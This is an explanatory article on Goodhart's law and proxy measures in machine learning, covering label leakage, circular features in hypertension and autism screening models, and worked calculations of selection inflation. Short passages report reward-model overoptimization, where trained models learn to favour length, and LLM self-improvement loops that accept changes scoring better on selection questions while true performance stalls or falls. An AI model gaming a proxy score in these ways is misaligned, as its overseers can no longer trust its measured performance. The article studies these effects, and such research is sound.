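# Goodhart's law and proxy features: how a measurement that defines an outcome can make a learned model look better than it is

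## Goodhart's law, proxies and inputs that define the outcome

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measurement becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where a model usually learns from a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what its makers care about, such as a diagnosis code for an illness or a rating for a good answer. A model's score against a proxy can rise without the model becoming more useful. This can happen, for example, when the model's inputs include part of the measurement that defines the right answer.

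### A model for high blood pressure

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, built a model to identify people likely to develop hypertension, or lasting high blood pressure, while it could still be prevented. They used Maine's electronic health records, which cover almost 95% of the state's people. The model learned to use the 2013 records of 823,627 people, none of whom had a hypertension diagnosis on file, to predict who would get a diagnosis code for it in 2014. That code is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict and is scored against. Each piece of information the model receives when it makes a prediction is a feature, or input. The final model used 169 features, 98 of which were prescriptions.

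A model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers use a held-out test, which scores it on labelled examples kept out of its training. Ye and colleagues tested their model on data from the following year, with features from 2014 and diagnoses from 2015, for 680,810 people, of whom 60,065 received the diagnosis. The model reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) of 0.870, which means it had an 87% chance of giving a higher risk score to a random person who received the diagnosis than to a random person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0, and earlier hypertension models had scored 0.71 to 0.81. AUROC also depends on who is in the test. Almost 60% of the people in this one were under 35, and most of them were easy to rank low. Among people aged 65 and over, the same model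 scored 0.744.

Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, examined the ranking of features by importance in Ye and colleagues' appendix. Five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. Someone who takes them in 2014 and first gets the diagnosis code in 2015 may well have had hypertension all along without it being recorded, and a doctor who sees the prescription could guess this without a model. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUROC without the drugs but did not estimate it, so their letter leaves open the size of the inflation, which is the measured score minus the score the model would get on its intended task.

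The criticism has limits, because doctors also prescribe lisinopril and losartan for heart failure, so a prescription does not prove that a patient has hypertension. The model also predicted its stated target, who would receive a new diagnosis code, and a clinic could make good use of it to find patients whose records lack a diagnosis. But Ye and colleagues hoped to reach people before they developed hypertension, which is no longer possible for those already being treated for it.

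### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern said

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper) described running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other central banks were having similar trouble. Each had set a target for the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock, but in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalled that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, he generalized this into a law that an observed statistical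 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

Goodhart meant his law more or less as a joke. He later wrote that it rested on a few observations, unlike the Lucas critique. That critique is the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart had real relationships in mind, not chance correlations. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and births some time later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying.

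The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar problem in the same decade, with school tests as one of his examples. His law holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives Campbell priority and treats the two discoveries as independent. The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin in a 1997 work about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as everybody comes to expect one.

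The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, one of which an authority uses to control the other, and it can hold without anyone cheating. Campbell's is about people under pressure, and it predicts damage to the schooling as well as to the test score. Strathern's covers any measure and any target, and it omits Goodhart's qualifier "tend to".

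The Maine model fits none of them neatly. No patient took lisinopril to raise a risk score, and the relationship between the prescriptions and the diagnosis held up in the following year, which is why the held-out test did not reveal a problem. The AUROC had stopped being a good measure, if one reads it as a measure of how well the model finds people before they fall ill. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) extends the law in the same direction by counting overfitting as an instance. In overfitting, a model fits its training examples so closely that its score on them no longer indicates how it will do on new ones.

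### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four categories. In their model, a decision-maker cares about a goal *G* but can only see a metric *M*, so keeps the options for which *M* exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising in this way destroys the statistical relationship between *M* and *G*. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed.

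The regressional variant requires only an imperfect metric. Suppose *M* equals *G* plus random noise. Options with a very high *M* then tend to have both a high *G* and noise that happened to raise their score, so the option with the highest *M* is usually worse than it looks. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play. *Embedded Agency* rates this the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes", meaning discount a high reading towards the average, and by more when the measure is noisier), whereas Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no one can avoid it. Both can be right, because discounting corrects the forecast of how good the chosen player will be, but if every candidate's reading is equally noisy, it doesn't change the ranking or the choice.

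The amount of harm depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, enormous errors are more common than enormously good options. The metric and the goal then correlate negatively among the top scorers, and selecting more strongly on the metric makes the outcome worse.

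In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the outcome no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit is a fair guide to storm damage on ordinary days but a poor one in a hurricane. This failure can be sudden, which makes it harder to foresee than a steady drift caused by noise.

The causal variant arises when the decision-maker intervenes in the system instead of just choosing among options. A planner who fills a windy valley with windmills slows the wind the plan relied on. This can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly.

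Adversarial failures need a second party with its own goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant call supposed history, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Label, feature or training objective

A proxy can occupy three positions in a machine-learning system, and the position largely decides what one can do about it.

The proxy can be the label. The Maine model's label was a diagnosis code, which stands in for the disease and may be recorded months or years after the disease begins. A better label has to come from a different measurement of the outcome, not from work on the model.

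A proxy can also be a feature, which is not a problem in itself. Maine's records withheld diagnoses of mental illness for privacy reasons, so Ye and colleagues used psychiatric drugs as declared proxies for them. In the same model, blood-pressure drugs were undeclared proxies for the condition the model was supposed to predict. Researchers can check a suspect feature by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how the score changes.

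Finally, a proxy can be the training objective, the quantity a model is trained to maximise. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict human ratings of answers, then use its output as the objective for another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers are both better and longer, so the reward model may learn to favour length, and training another model to maximise its score then produces longer answers that are no better. This position is the closest to Goodhart's central banks, because training changes the behaviour that produced the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

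The same measurement can be an input in one study and the label in another. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, a 2026 study, followed 13,519 men who were free of hypertension in 2014. Its label was the dispensing of blood-pressure drugs over the next ten years, which 1,310 of the men met. Using 25 features recorded at the start, its models reached an AUROC of about 0.77. That is inside the older range of 0.71 to 0.81 and well below Maine's 0.870, which is consistent with the drugs having contributed much of the Maine model's performance. The comparison is inconclusive because the Australian study covered only men, had far fewer features and looked ten years ahead instead of one.

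### Defining inputs and what people confuse them with

A defining input is a feature that is part of the rule that assigned the label. Some authors call it a "circular feature". A model that relies on a defining input makes a circular prediction, which mainly recomputes the label's definition. Medical researchers have an older term, incorporation bias, for overlap between a predictor and the definition of the outcome.

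*Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, a 2026 study from Tanzania, used blood-pressure readings as its main predictors, and blood-pressure thresholds also defined its outcome. The study acknowledges this overlap and does not interpret its high AUROC as prediction of future disease. It argues instead that the model can detect a consistent pattern of raised pressure more reliably than a clinician who checks one noisy reading against a threshold at a single visit. This is a reasonable use of the model, but a much weaker claim than prediction. The study also tested the model on an independent dataset, which cannot remove the overlap if the same thresholds define the labels there.

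Defining inputs differ from spurious correlates, though people often group them together. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues mention the textbook example of a spurious correlate, a patient's ID number. In a dataset pooled from several hospitals, patients of a cancer hospital tend to have similar numbers, so a model can learn to associate those numbers with cancer. That association is an accident of how the data were pooled, and it fails at the next hospital. A defining input works wherever doctors apply the same definition. Testing at a new site is therefore a good way to catch a model's reliance on ID numbers, but it will tend to confirm a defining input.

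Features that define the outcome are also often confused with features leaked from the future, which hold values that nobody would have at the moment of prediction. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues used real data from COVID-19 patients to predict admission to intensive care, with and without mechanical ventilation as a feature. Patients usually go on a ventilator only after admission. Removing the ventilator feature lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of flagged patients who really were admitted, from 0.49 to 0.17. Timestamps can expose a leaked feature, but not a blood-pressure reading that a nurse took before the prediction and that already meets the definition of the disease. A feature can have both faults when the defining measurement comes from the visit at which the doctor made the diagnosis. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*,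 a 2026 systematic review, lists variables that encode the outcome and information from after the prediction date as separate mechanisms.

Maine's blood-pressure drugs don't fit neatly into these categories. The prescriptions were a consequence of the disease, and they appeared in the records before the diagnosis code that defined the label. So they did not define the label or come from the future in the ordinary sense, and they were not an accident of sampling.

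### Leakage, and how common it is

Most of this is known as leakage. Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues defined it in *Leakage in data mining* (2012) as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Which information a model can legitimately use depends on what the model is for.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide leakage into eight types under three headings. One heading covers failures to keep training and test data apart, such as duplicate records in both or feature selection on the whole dataset. Another covers test data that do not represent the population the claim is about, for instance because the same patients appear in training and testing, or because the test data predate the training data. The remaining heading, illegitimate features,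 has no subdivisions, and their example is the hypertension drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this information would not be available for a new patient, and that if it were, the prediction would be trivial. They leave this class undivided because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues go further, arguing that no statistical method can detect leakage without an account of how the predictors lead to the outcome over time.

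Defining inputs fit the 2012 definition of leakage better than the 2023 one. In the 2023 definition, Kapoor and Narayanan describe leakage in general as a spurious relationship that will be absent from the population of scientific interest. The relationship between a defining input and its label is real and will be present in every population, but it provides no new information because the input defines the label.

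Using proxies for the outcome as features can greatly inflate a model's score. In the preprint of the same work, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers reporting that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One of the papers used such proxies and reported near-perfect accuracy. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

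Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, included 41 papers from 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. Together, those papers identify errors in 648 others. That total depends on which reviews happened to exist, so it is weak evidence of how common leakage is. It is also not a count of circular predictions, since only seven of the 41 entries name illegitimate features, and most of those also name other faults. The seven include the letter about Maine and a 2023 review in law, the largest entry on the list, which found pitfalls in 156 of the 171 papers it examined.

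## How a proxy inflates a score, in two calculations

Selecting for high scores can inflate a score through luck alone, and measuring again usually reveals this. Giving a model an input that defines the outcome also inflates its score, but that inflation remains when the test is repeated. Both effects can be calculated by hand.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose 100 candidates, such as job applicants, drugs or versions of a model, each have a true quality *G* that nobody can see. People see only a measure *M* = *G* + *e*, where *e* is a random error. *G* and *e* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone picks the candidate with the highest *M*.

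The variances of independent quantities add, so *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected measure is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. *G* and *e* have the same distribution and are weighted equally in the sum, so on average each contributes half of any total. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.8, and the rest of its measure is luck. The measure overstates the winner's quality on average, even though it is unbiased for a candidate picked at random.

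| Number of candidates | Winner's expected measure | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The split depends on how much the error varies relative to the quality. The genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is the variance of *G* divided by the variance of *M*, which equals the squared correlation between them, ρ². In the example, ρ is 0.71 and ρ² is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the lead is genuine, and with a correlation of 0.5, only 25% is. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) states that choosing from more candidates increases the genuine gain and the wasted part in fixed proportion.

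Selecting by *M* can still be useful when ρ² is low. Someone who could see *G* directly would pick a candidate with an expected quality of 2.51, and choosing by *M* achieves 71% of that. The correlation ρ is the share of the possible improvement that selection captures, while ρ² is the share of the measured improvement that is real. With a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the winner's measured lead is luck, but the choice still captures half of the possible improvement.

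### Luck in self-improving models and on leaderboards

Animal breeders have used the same rule since the 1930s as the breeder's equation, which multiplies the measured advantage of the selected parents by the heritable share of the variation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied it to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions, scored them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 questions not used for selection. When the model selected on 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average of its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The formula for normal distributions predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points, but it overestimated the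 share where the true effects of the rewrites had heavy tails (extreme values were fairly common).

The inflation also built up over many rounds. In the pre-registered part of the study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection questions than on the held-out ones when selection used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

Repeated selection can lower true performance. A change that lowers it by one standard deviation of the measurement error will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the harmful change appears as a gain of about half a standard deviation. If all the proposed changes are slightly and equally harmful, a system that keeps whatever looks better will get worse while every accepted change shows a gain. Hu and Tang derive this result for the case where each round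 uses a fresh set of questions, and they classify it as regressional Goodhart. They saw a decline in exploratory runs, which reused their questions, but not in the pre-registered ones.

On public leaderboards the effect is smaller because the tests are longer. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks on which 173 models had scores. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%, and the paper estimates that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that. This matters because the leads are small. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the paper's estimates for the top position range from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

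A developer can also inflate a score by privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with submitting one. The closer the variants are in true quality, the more of that gain is due to chance.

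Measuring again exposes this kind of inflation. If the winner of the 100 candidates takes a second test with a new, independent error, its expected score is 1.8, which is its true quality. Xu and colleagues checked their method this way by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. But a second test removes only the part of the error that changes between tests, so it wouldn't help the basketball team that drafts on height, which would get the same heights again.

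### When more selection stops helping

In the table above, quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare so quickly that a huge total most likely combines moderately large quality with a moderately large error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because expected quality keeps increasing even as the correlation between measure and quality weakens among the selected candidates.

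El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also covers a case between this one and the harmful power law. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in error divides the number of cases beyond it by the same factor. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it removes the same proportion of candidates at every level of quality. The mix of good and bad among the survivors stays the same, so further selection neither raises nor lowers expected quality.

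Strong selection does harm when the error follows a power law. If the threshold is 100, a candidate with quality 1 needs an error of at least 99 to pass, and a candidate with quality 0 needs at least 100. Under the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the better candidate is only about 2.5% more likely to pass. The survivors are then almost a random sample, and their average quality returns to what it was before selection.

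Harm here means a loss compared with milder selection. As long as the error is independent of quality, a better candidate is at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so selecting on *M* cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both limits under somewhat stricter conditions. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to its starting average. If the error has a light tail and the goal has no upper bound, the expected goal grows without limit.

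The correlation ρ between a measure and a goal shows little about which case applies. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest √(1/ρ² − 1) as a rough minimum for the fraction of candidates that can be safely selected. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them, and safely selecting only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal example, a correlation of 0.71 was enough to make choosing one candidate in 100 clearly worthwhile.

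Optimizing a measure can give a worse outcome than random choice when the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose developers underestimate how much people's tastes shift towards what it shows them. Across 100,000 settings, users' measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. True satisfaction was 56,539 at the best setting, but only 986 at the setting with the highest measured satisfaction. They also prove that the expected value of the goal can fall without limit if the error has its thickest tail where the goal is worst.

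When the error and the goal are dependent, the tails alone do not determine the outcome, and their effect can also reverse. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal towards its minimum and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Kwa and colleagues concede that the two are probably not independent in practice. A commenter on the forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic* says assuming independence is implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different situations.

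*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from these results that nobody can write down a goal as complex as human preferences, so nobody can know the tail of the error or say in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper considers harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for a limit on optimisation. The point about prediction is sound, but the theorems don't fully support the case for harm as the default. The paper states that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, but in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential example the error has the thicker tail and quality levels off rather than falling. Developers who cannot predict a turning point may still be able to detect one if they can measure the goal directly on a small sample during optimisation.

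### A test that defines the illness

The second calculation involves no random error. A clinic has 1,000 patients and defines a disease by a blood test. The 200 patients whose test value passes a threshold are ill by definition. Model A receives the test value among its inputs, learns the threshold and classifies everyone correctly. Model B receives other information, such as age and symptoms, but not the test value. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 60%, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 85%. It correctly classifies 120 of the 200 ill patients and 680 of the 800 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80%.

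Now suppose half of the patients have not had the test when the clinic uses the models. Of these 500 untested patients, 100 have an unmeasured value past the threshold. Model A treats a missing value as normal, as happens when software fills gaps with a typical value. It is right about all 500 tested patients and the 400 untested healthy ones, so its accuracy is still 90%. But it finds none of the 100 untested ill patients, while Model B finds 60.

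| Method | Accuracy | Ill patients found, of 200 | Untested ill patients found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| Model B | 80% | 120 | 60 |
| The test where there is one, otherwise model B | 90% | 160 | 60 |
| Calling everyone healthy | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Even among the untested patients alone, both models score 80%, A by classifying everyone as healthy and B by finding 60 ill people while raising 60 false alarms. A's AUROC for these patients is only 0.5, because it gives them all the same score, whereas B's is 0.725. Unlike A, B can also help the clinic choose which of them to test. Testing the 120 it flags would reveal 60 cases, whereas testing 120 at random would reveal about 24. The clinic needs neither model for the tested patients, because it can read their results.

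The size of the inflation therefore depends on the task and the score. If the task is to find illness in untested people, A's accuracy is inflated by 20 points (100% against 80%) and its sensitivity by 100 points. The example overstates B's performance a little because it assumes that B works equally well on tested and untested patients. Doctors tend to test people they suspect of being ill, so the untested cases may be harder to recognise.

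In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) observed the same kind of collapse in a real patent search system, whose score fell from 100% to 0% when they blanked out the defining inputs.

### Why a held-out test cannot reveal this

Calculating the 90% in the table requires knowing which untested patients are ill. A held-out test set lacks that information, because its labels come from applying the same rule to recorded test values. If its makers leave out patients without a recorded value, A scores 100% on the rest, however large the set is.

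If they count everyone without a value as healthy, Model A again scores 100%, because its treatment of missing values now matches the labels. Model B's 60 correct flags among the untested patients count as false alarms, and the 40 untested ill patients it missed count as correct, so its accuracy is 78%. The test thus overrates A by 10 points and lowers B's score for finding ill people whom the records list as healthy.

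More data or a different split would not change this. A also cannot learn a fallback for missing values from such data, because the rule produces no patients with a correct label but no test value. A developer can create such examples by blanking out the value for a random share of the training patients while keeping their labels. Doing the same in the held-out set would show how A performs without the input that defines the label.

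Being suspicious of very high scores can help where testing does not. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists implausibly high performance from one or a few features as a sign that the inputs contain the label or a "deterministic proxy" for it. A score of 100% should prompt a check for such inputs. But if a defining input forms only part of the rule, or if the records contain errors, the score may be only 90%, which might not prompt a check.

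A high score from a defining input can be legitimate when it measures what people want to know. *CardioMeta* (2026), a study of models for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, reports results with and without direct diagnostic evidence among the inputs. All its models improved substantially with that evidence, but the study treats those results as addressing "a different question", namely how well a model can identify documented disease when current diagnostic measurements are present. Reporting both scores shows how much of the performance depends on the defining inputs.

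### Why the other features stop mattering

Including the input that defines the label also hides what the other inputs could contribute. The rule computes the label *Y* from the test value *T* alone, so the probability of being labelled ill given *T* is always 0 or 1, and adding the other features *X* does not change it. Age and symptoms may be closely related to the disease, as B's results show, but once a model has the test value, they provide no further information about the label.

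Hagmann and Riezler call the effect on a trained model "nullification" and prove it for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. If such a model can represent the labelling rule, then with enough data the curves for all features outside the rule flatten to zero. Their statistical test for circularity relies on this. A ranking of model A's features by importance would therefore put age and symptoms at the bottom, and a researcher looking for new signs of the disease could wrongly conclude that they are irrelevant.

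### Is circular prediction a case of Goodhart's law?

There is a good argument that this is a case of Goodhart's law, with the score as the measure and usefulness as the goal. Training is a form of optimisation. It searches a large set of possible models for one that agrees with the labels, and the easiest way to agree is to use the input that defines them. Suppose no model of the clinic's patients can score above 85% without the test value. Up to 85%, a higher score usually means a more useful model. Every model above 85% relies on the test value and may be worthless for untested patients. Selecting models with very high scores therefore destroys the relationship between score and usefulness, which is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by a Goodhart effect.

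But Goodhart's own law is about a regularity that collapses under pressure. Here the obvious regularity, between the test value and the label, cannot collapse because the test value defines the label. Nobody puts pressure on the measurement either, since the patients' blood values are the same whether or not a model uses them.

A further objection is that the two calculations give different results when nothing is optimised. In the first, having only one candidate means there is no selection, so the expected inflation is zero. In the second, a doctor who writes down the threshold by hand, without training a model or comparing alternatives, still scores 100%. Optimisation explains how a model comes to rely on the defining input, but not why the score is misleading. Even without optimisation, the score is a poor measure of usefulness for any model that receives the test value.

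Of the four variants, extremal Goodhart fits best, because the usual relationship between score and usefulness ends at 85%. The fit is imperfect because extremal failures normally appear under strong optimisation. *Embedded Agency* describes typical outputs as avoiding these failures and "optimizing too hard" as causing them. But even a weak learner finds a defining input early, and a model that only checks whether the value is above the threshold gets a perfect score.

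The regressional variant does not fit, because A's score would not fall on a second test. The adversarial variant fits only if someone, such as a contestant in a competition, adds the input knowingly. The causal variant comes closer. It includes cases in which the decision-maker sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes grades. Similarly, a developer who adds the test value to the inputs raises the score without making the model more useful to untested patients. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning without regard to causal structure can itself separate a proxy from its goal, so the causal variant may not need a deliberate intervention. The comparison with grades is imperfect, however, because the test value remains an accurate measurement, while altered grades no longer reflect what students know.

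Whether circular prediction counts as Goodhart's law depends on how broadly one uses the name. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that even the regressional variant is not what the original law seems to be about, and that any natural definition that includes it would be very broad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the broad definition when they count overfitting, and anyone who accepts it has little reason to exclude circular prediction. On the narrow definition, circular prediction is a fault in the evaluation, which training then exploits. The narrow definition is the better guide to a remedy, because milder optimisation would at most leave model A with a slightly misplaced threshold, and re-evaluating it with the same labels would confirm its score. The developer has to withhold the test value from the model or establish who is ill without using the test.

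## Autism screening models trained on the answers that set the label

A widely used public dataset has almost the same structure as the invented example of the clinic with the blood test. *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017) contains the records of 704 adults who filled in the AQ-10, a ten-question form that helps decide whether someone should have a full autism assessment. Each answer earns 0 or 1 point. The file has columns for each answer and for details such as age, sex and jaundice at birth, plus a yes-or-no autism column that researchers use as the label.

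No clinician filled in that last column. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, compared it with the sum of the ten answers and found that one rule reproduces it in all 704 records:

label = yes if A1 + A2 + … + A10 ≥ 7, otherwise no

A similar file of 1,054 toddler records uses a different ten-item checklist and the same kind of rule, with a threshold of 4. The ten answers are therefore defining inputs, and together they fully define the label.

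Models that receive these answers get very high scores. *An Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Early Diagnosis of Autism* (2023) used the ten answers and ten other features "to identify ASD patients" (people with autism spectrum disorder). Its best models reached 100% accuracy on a children's version of the data and 97.14% on the adult version. Erkan and Thanh reported 100% for one type of model in every experiment on complete adult, adolescent and child records. An exact rule sets the labels and leaves no hard cases, so the 97.14% shows only that the model learned the addition imperfectly, not that adults were harder to diagnose. Even a model that used the wrong threshold could agree with 91.9% of the adult labels. A held-out test can't expose these problems, because its labels come from the same addition.

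Ubaida and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether they can compute the label from the features by hand before reporting a model's accuracy. *ASD-Bench* (2026), a new benchmark for autism models, still supplies the ten answers as features. It merges Thabtah's data with a second set of records from the same screening app, for a total of 4,068 records.

### Scores without the answers

In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) tested models with and without the questionnaire answers. They combined the toddler file with a larger AQ-10 file of 6,075 children, adolescents and adults. The personal details were age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism.

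| Inputs | People | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers, personal details | All | 1.000 |
| Ten answers, personal details | All | 0.946 |
| Personal details | All | 0.766 |
| Personal details | AQ-10 file only | 0.733 |
| Personal details | Toddler file only | 0.615 |
| Personal details without age or age group | All | 0.536 |

Even the score of 0.766 is inflated by combining the two files. In the toddler file 69% of the labels are positive, against about 30% in the AQ-10 file, so a model can do fairly well by using age to infer which file a record came from. The score is lower within either file.

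Ben Ammar and Karamti tested a threshold of 6 on the AQ-10 file and found 1,076 people who reached it but had a negative label, so they describe the rule there as approximate. Yet several of their models made essentially no errors with the total score, which would be very unlikely if the label depended only loosely on that score. A threshold of 7, as in the 704-record file, may fit better. The fall to 0.946 without the total is harder to explain, since the answers should add up to it. Perhaps the answers and totals in the AQ-10 file do not always agree.

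The fall from 1.000 to 0.733 shows how much the models depended on the questionnaire. Neither file records who is autistic, so these data can't show how much the original score overstated the models' ability to detect autism. A model that predicts someone's questionnaire result from age and family history is also of little use, because the questionnaire itself takes only ten answers.

Ubaida and colleagues found the same rule behind the high score of a more elaborate system. The system combined brain scans with the adult and toddler questionnaire files. Its published balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.999, but the scans contributed very little to that figure. Without the two files, balanced accuracy fell to 0.637. Removing them took away the questionnaire respondents as well as their answers, so this was not an ablation in the usual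 sense. The remaining task, recognising a clinical diagnosis from the scans of 871 other people, was much harder.

### Eight items out of 29

An earlier case is harder to judge, because its aim was to shorten a long examination. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a trained examiner spends 30 to 60 minutes prompting a person to interact and play, then scores a list of behaviours. Module 1, for children who speak little or not at all, has 29 items. A scoring rule adds up some of them (14 in the revised version), and two cut-offs on the total sort children into autism, autism spectrum (a milder group) and non-spectrum.

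In *Use of Machine Learning to Shorten Observation-based Screening and Diagnosis of Autism*, Wall, Kosmicki and colleagues (2012) trained models on the ADOS Module 1 scores of 612 people classified as having autism and 15 classified as non-spectrum. The classifications came from the ADOS itself. A decision-tree model that used eight of the 29 items reproduced them with 100% accuracy. On two other collections, of 110 and 336 people with autism, it missed only two people. Its specificity was 94%, on a control group that included simulated children because the researchers had so few real controls.

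These figures are less impressive than they look. Calling all 627 people autistic would have been 97.6% accurate. The analysis also left out the middle group, which is the hardest to classify. The simulated children were made by recombining scores from the training data, so they were not an independent test. A model trained to reproduce the official scoring rule would almost inevitably overlap with it, yet Wall and colleagues present the overlap between their eight items and the rule as a sign of "high test validity".

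A companion paper, *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, did the same for the ADI-R, a 93-question interview with parents. A seven-question version agreed with the full interview for 99.97% of 2,867 people with autism. The separate test data contained only 17 people without autism, and the short version misclassified eight of them.

### The re-analysis

Bone and colleagues challenged both papers in 2015, and their conference abstract *Machine Learning and Autism Diagnostics* outlines the criticism. Their main objection to the eight-item ADOS is that it saves no time, a point a German research consortium repeats in *Study protocol of the ASD-Net*. An examiner scores each item from the whole session, and nobody has shown that the scores are valid without a full session. *Neurodevelopmental heterogeneity and computational approaches for understanding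 autism*, a 2019 review, also notes that examiners draw on the full encounter and on their training. Once the session is over and all the items have scores, the official rule is easy to apply and gives the official result by definition, so an approximation to it can only add errors.

Bone and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a later and larger download from the main source of Wall's data. Models restricted to the eight items had a balanced accuracy of 87%, against 95% for models restricted to the 21 discarded items. The gap reflects a difference of two children, because the eight-item model correctly classified nine of the 12 non-spectrum children and the other model 11. With so few non-spectrum children, the result is weak evidence of a failed replication.

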